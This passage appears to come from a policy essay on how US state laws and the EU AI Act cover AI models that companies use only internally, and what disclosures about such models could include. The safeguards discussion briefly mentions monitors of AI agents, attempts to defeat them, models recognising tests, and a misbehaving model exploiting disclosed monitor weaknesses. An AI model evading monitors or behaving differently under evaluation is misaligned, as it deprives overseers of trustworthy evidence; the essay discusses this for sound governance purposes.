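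Kwon and Casper find that the EU rules are also weak on models a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". A model that writes code for the next model's training run could therefore be exempt as development or covered as own use. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the detailed report with evaluation results is due only when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

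This partly contradicts Maheshwari and colleagues, who say that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code all require reports on the risks of internal use. The Code does require a model report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. But if companies submit that report only when they release a model, it covers past internal use only for released models, not for those they keep in-house.

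Even when a law covers internal use, the company often decides what counts. The California and New York laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. Developers can also decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Suppose a company reports any new version that scores at least three points higher than the previous one, and its internal model improves by 0.3 points a week. No weekly version would qualify, even though the model would gain almost four points in a quarter. Comparing each version with the last one reported would solve this problem.

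Regulators also cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. AIREA would let the Department of Energy demand model weights, but the department would have no reason to ask for those of a purely internal model. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state every two years, and Illinois requires a yearly filing. Officials can learn from these records which companies to contact, but not which models those companies have.

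Kwon and Casper acknowledge that drawing the line earlier has drawbacks. Researchers run a model constantly while developing it, so a law that treated every run as a deployment would interfere with ordinary experiments. Kwon and Casper also doubt that internal use always has a clear beginning, since a model can move gradually from experiments to daily work. But companies already identify a clear beginning for some models. Anthropic knew the date Mythos Preview went into internal use and held a 24-hour review before giving it to staff widely. A law could require a short report when a company makes that kind of decision, without interrupting the research before it.

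Other industries disclose earlier than AI developers do. Drug companies, for example, give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a drug, can help design its successor while it is still being tested, but if anything that makes early disclosure more useful for AI.

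### What developers could disclose about internal models

None of these laws says exactly what a company should reveal about a model it keeps to itself. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories:

| Category | What the developer would report | What outsiders would learn | What rivals or attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; benchmark scores; the share of computing they use | Whether a large advance has already happened | That a new training run has succeeded, and where the company is putting its resources |
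| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without supervision; how much of their work experts review | How far AI is contributing to its own development | New uses for AI and details of the company's research process |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; test results, including for evaluation awareness | Whether protections work, and whether the model recognises tests | Which weaknesses to exploit |
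| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Who can use the strongest models and who is responsible for them | Little of technical value, though access lists could help someone target employees |

The first category is the most useful for estimating frontier capability. A statement that an internal model is far better at cyberattacks than anything on sale would warn defenders even without a score. Rivals would also learn that such a model is possible, and might hurry as a result. Anthropic took that risk when it published detailed results for Mythos Preview, so the risk is evidently acceptable, at least to a company that wants recognition for its lead. A company whose rivals know less about its plans would lose more by disclosing.

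Benchmark scores would be more precise, but the two benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to saturation for the strongest models. A company could then publish an accurate score that didn't reflect most of its latest progress. Adding a comparison on harder private tasks would help, even if the company gave only a range.

Data on how a company uses its own models is harder to interpret. If a company reports that its model works unsupervised for days, the model may be very capable, or the company may be careless. The share of computing power it devotes to internal models is ambiguous in the same way, and reporting a sudden rise could push competitors to move more of their own computing into AI research. The company could protect its research plans by giving the exact figures to an outside evaluator and a broad summary to the public.

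Details of the safeguards deserve the most secrecy. A company can safely disclose that it monitors its agents and has tried to defeat the monitors, but a list of the attempts that succeeded could help an attacker or even a misbehaving model. The case for publishing evaluation awareness scores is stronger, because readers need them to judge how far to trust the other results, and they give an attacker very little help. Governance information is of almost no use to rivals or attackers, and the main objection to publishing it is that it could embarrass the company. That objection has some force, because a company that must publish every fault in its procedures may look for fewer of them.

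Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not agree to everything at once, so they would start with how the company responds to worrying behaviour, how internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the comparison of internal and public models directly addresses the capability gap, and only in broad terms. This is reasonable for a proposal about managing risk, but a legislator who mainly wanted the public to know how capable the best models are would add benchmark scores.

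Maheshwari and colleagues prefer a regular, separate report to a chapter in a system card, because the chapter would leave out a model like Model 2. A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce. They would add a report whenever a substantially more capable model goes into internal use, rather than wait for the next quarterly summary. Reports could focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model to keep the work manageable. They have designed a single format for California, New York and the EU.

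Someone still has to check these reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use the companies' published frameworks against them. But regulators would need contradictory evidence to do that, and evidence about an internal model may stay inside the company for years. The Illinois auditors could find some of it, and the rule against misleading statements gives them a reason to look for it.

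A true but vague statement, like Anthropic's in August about the pace of its research, would probably pass even then. A law that required a number, or a range narrow enough to rule something out, would give auditors a claim they could test.
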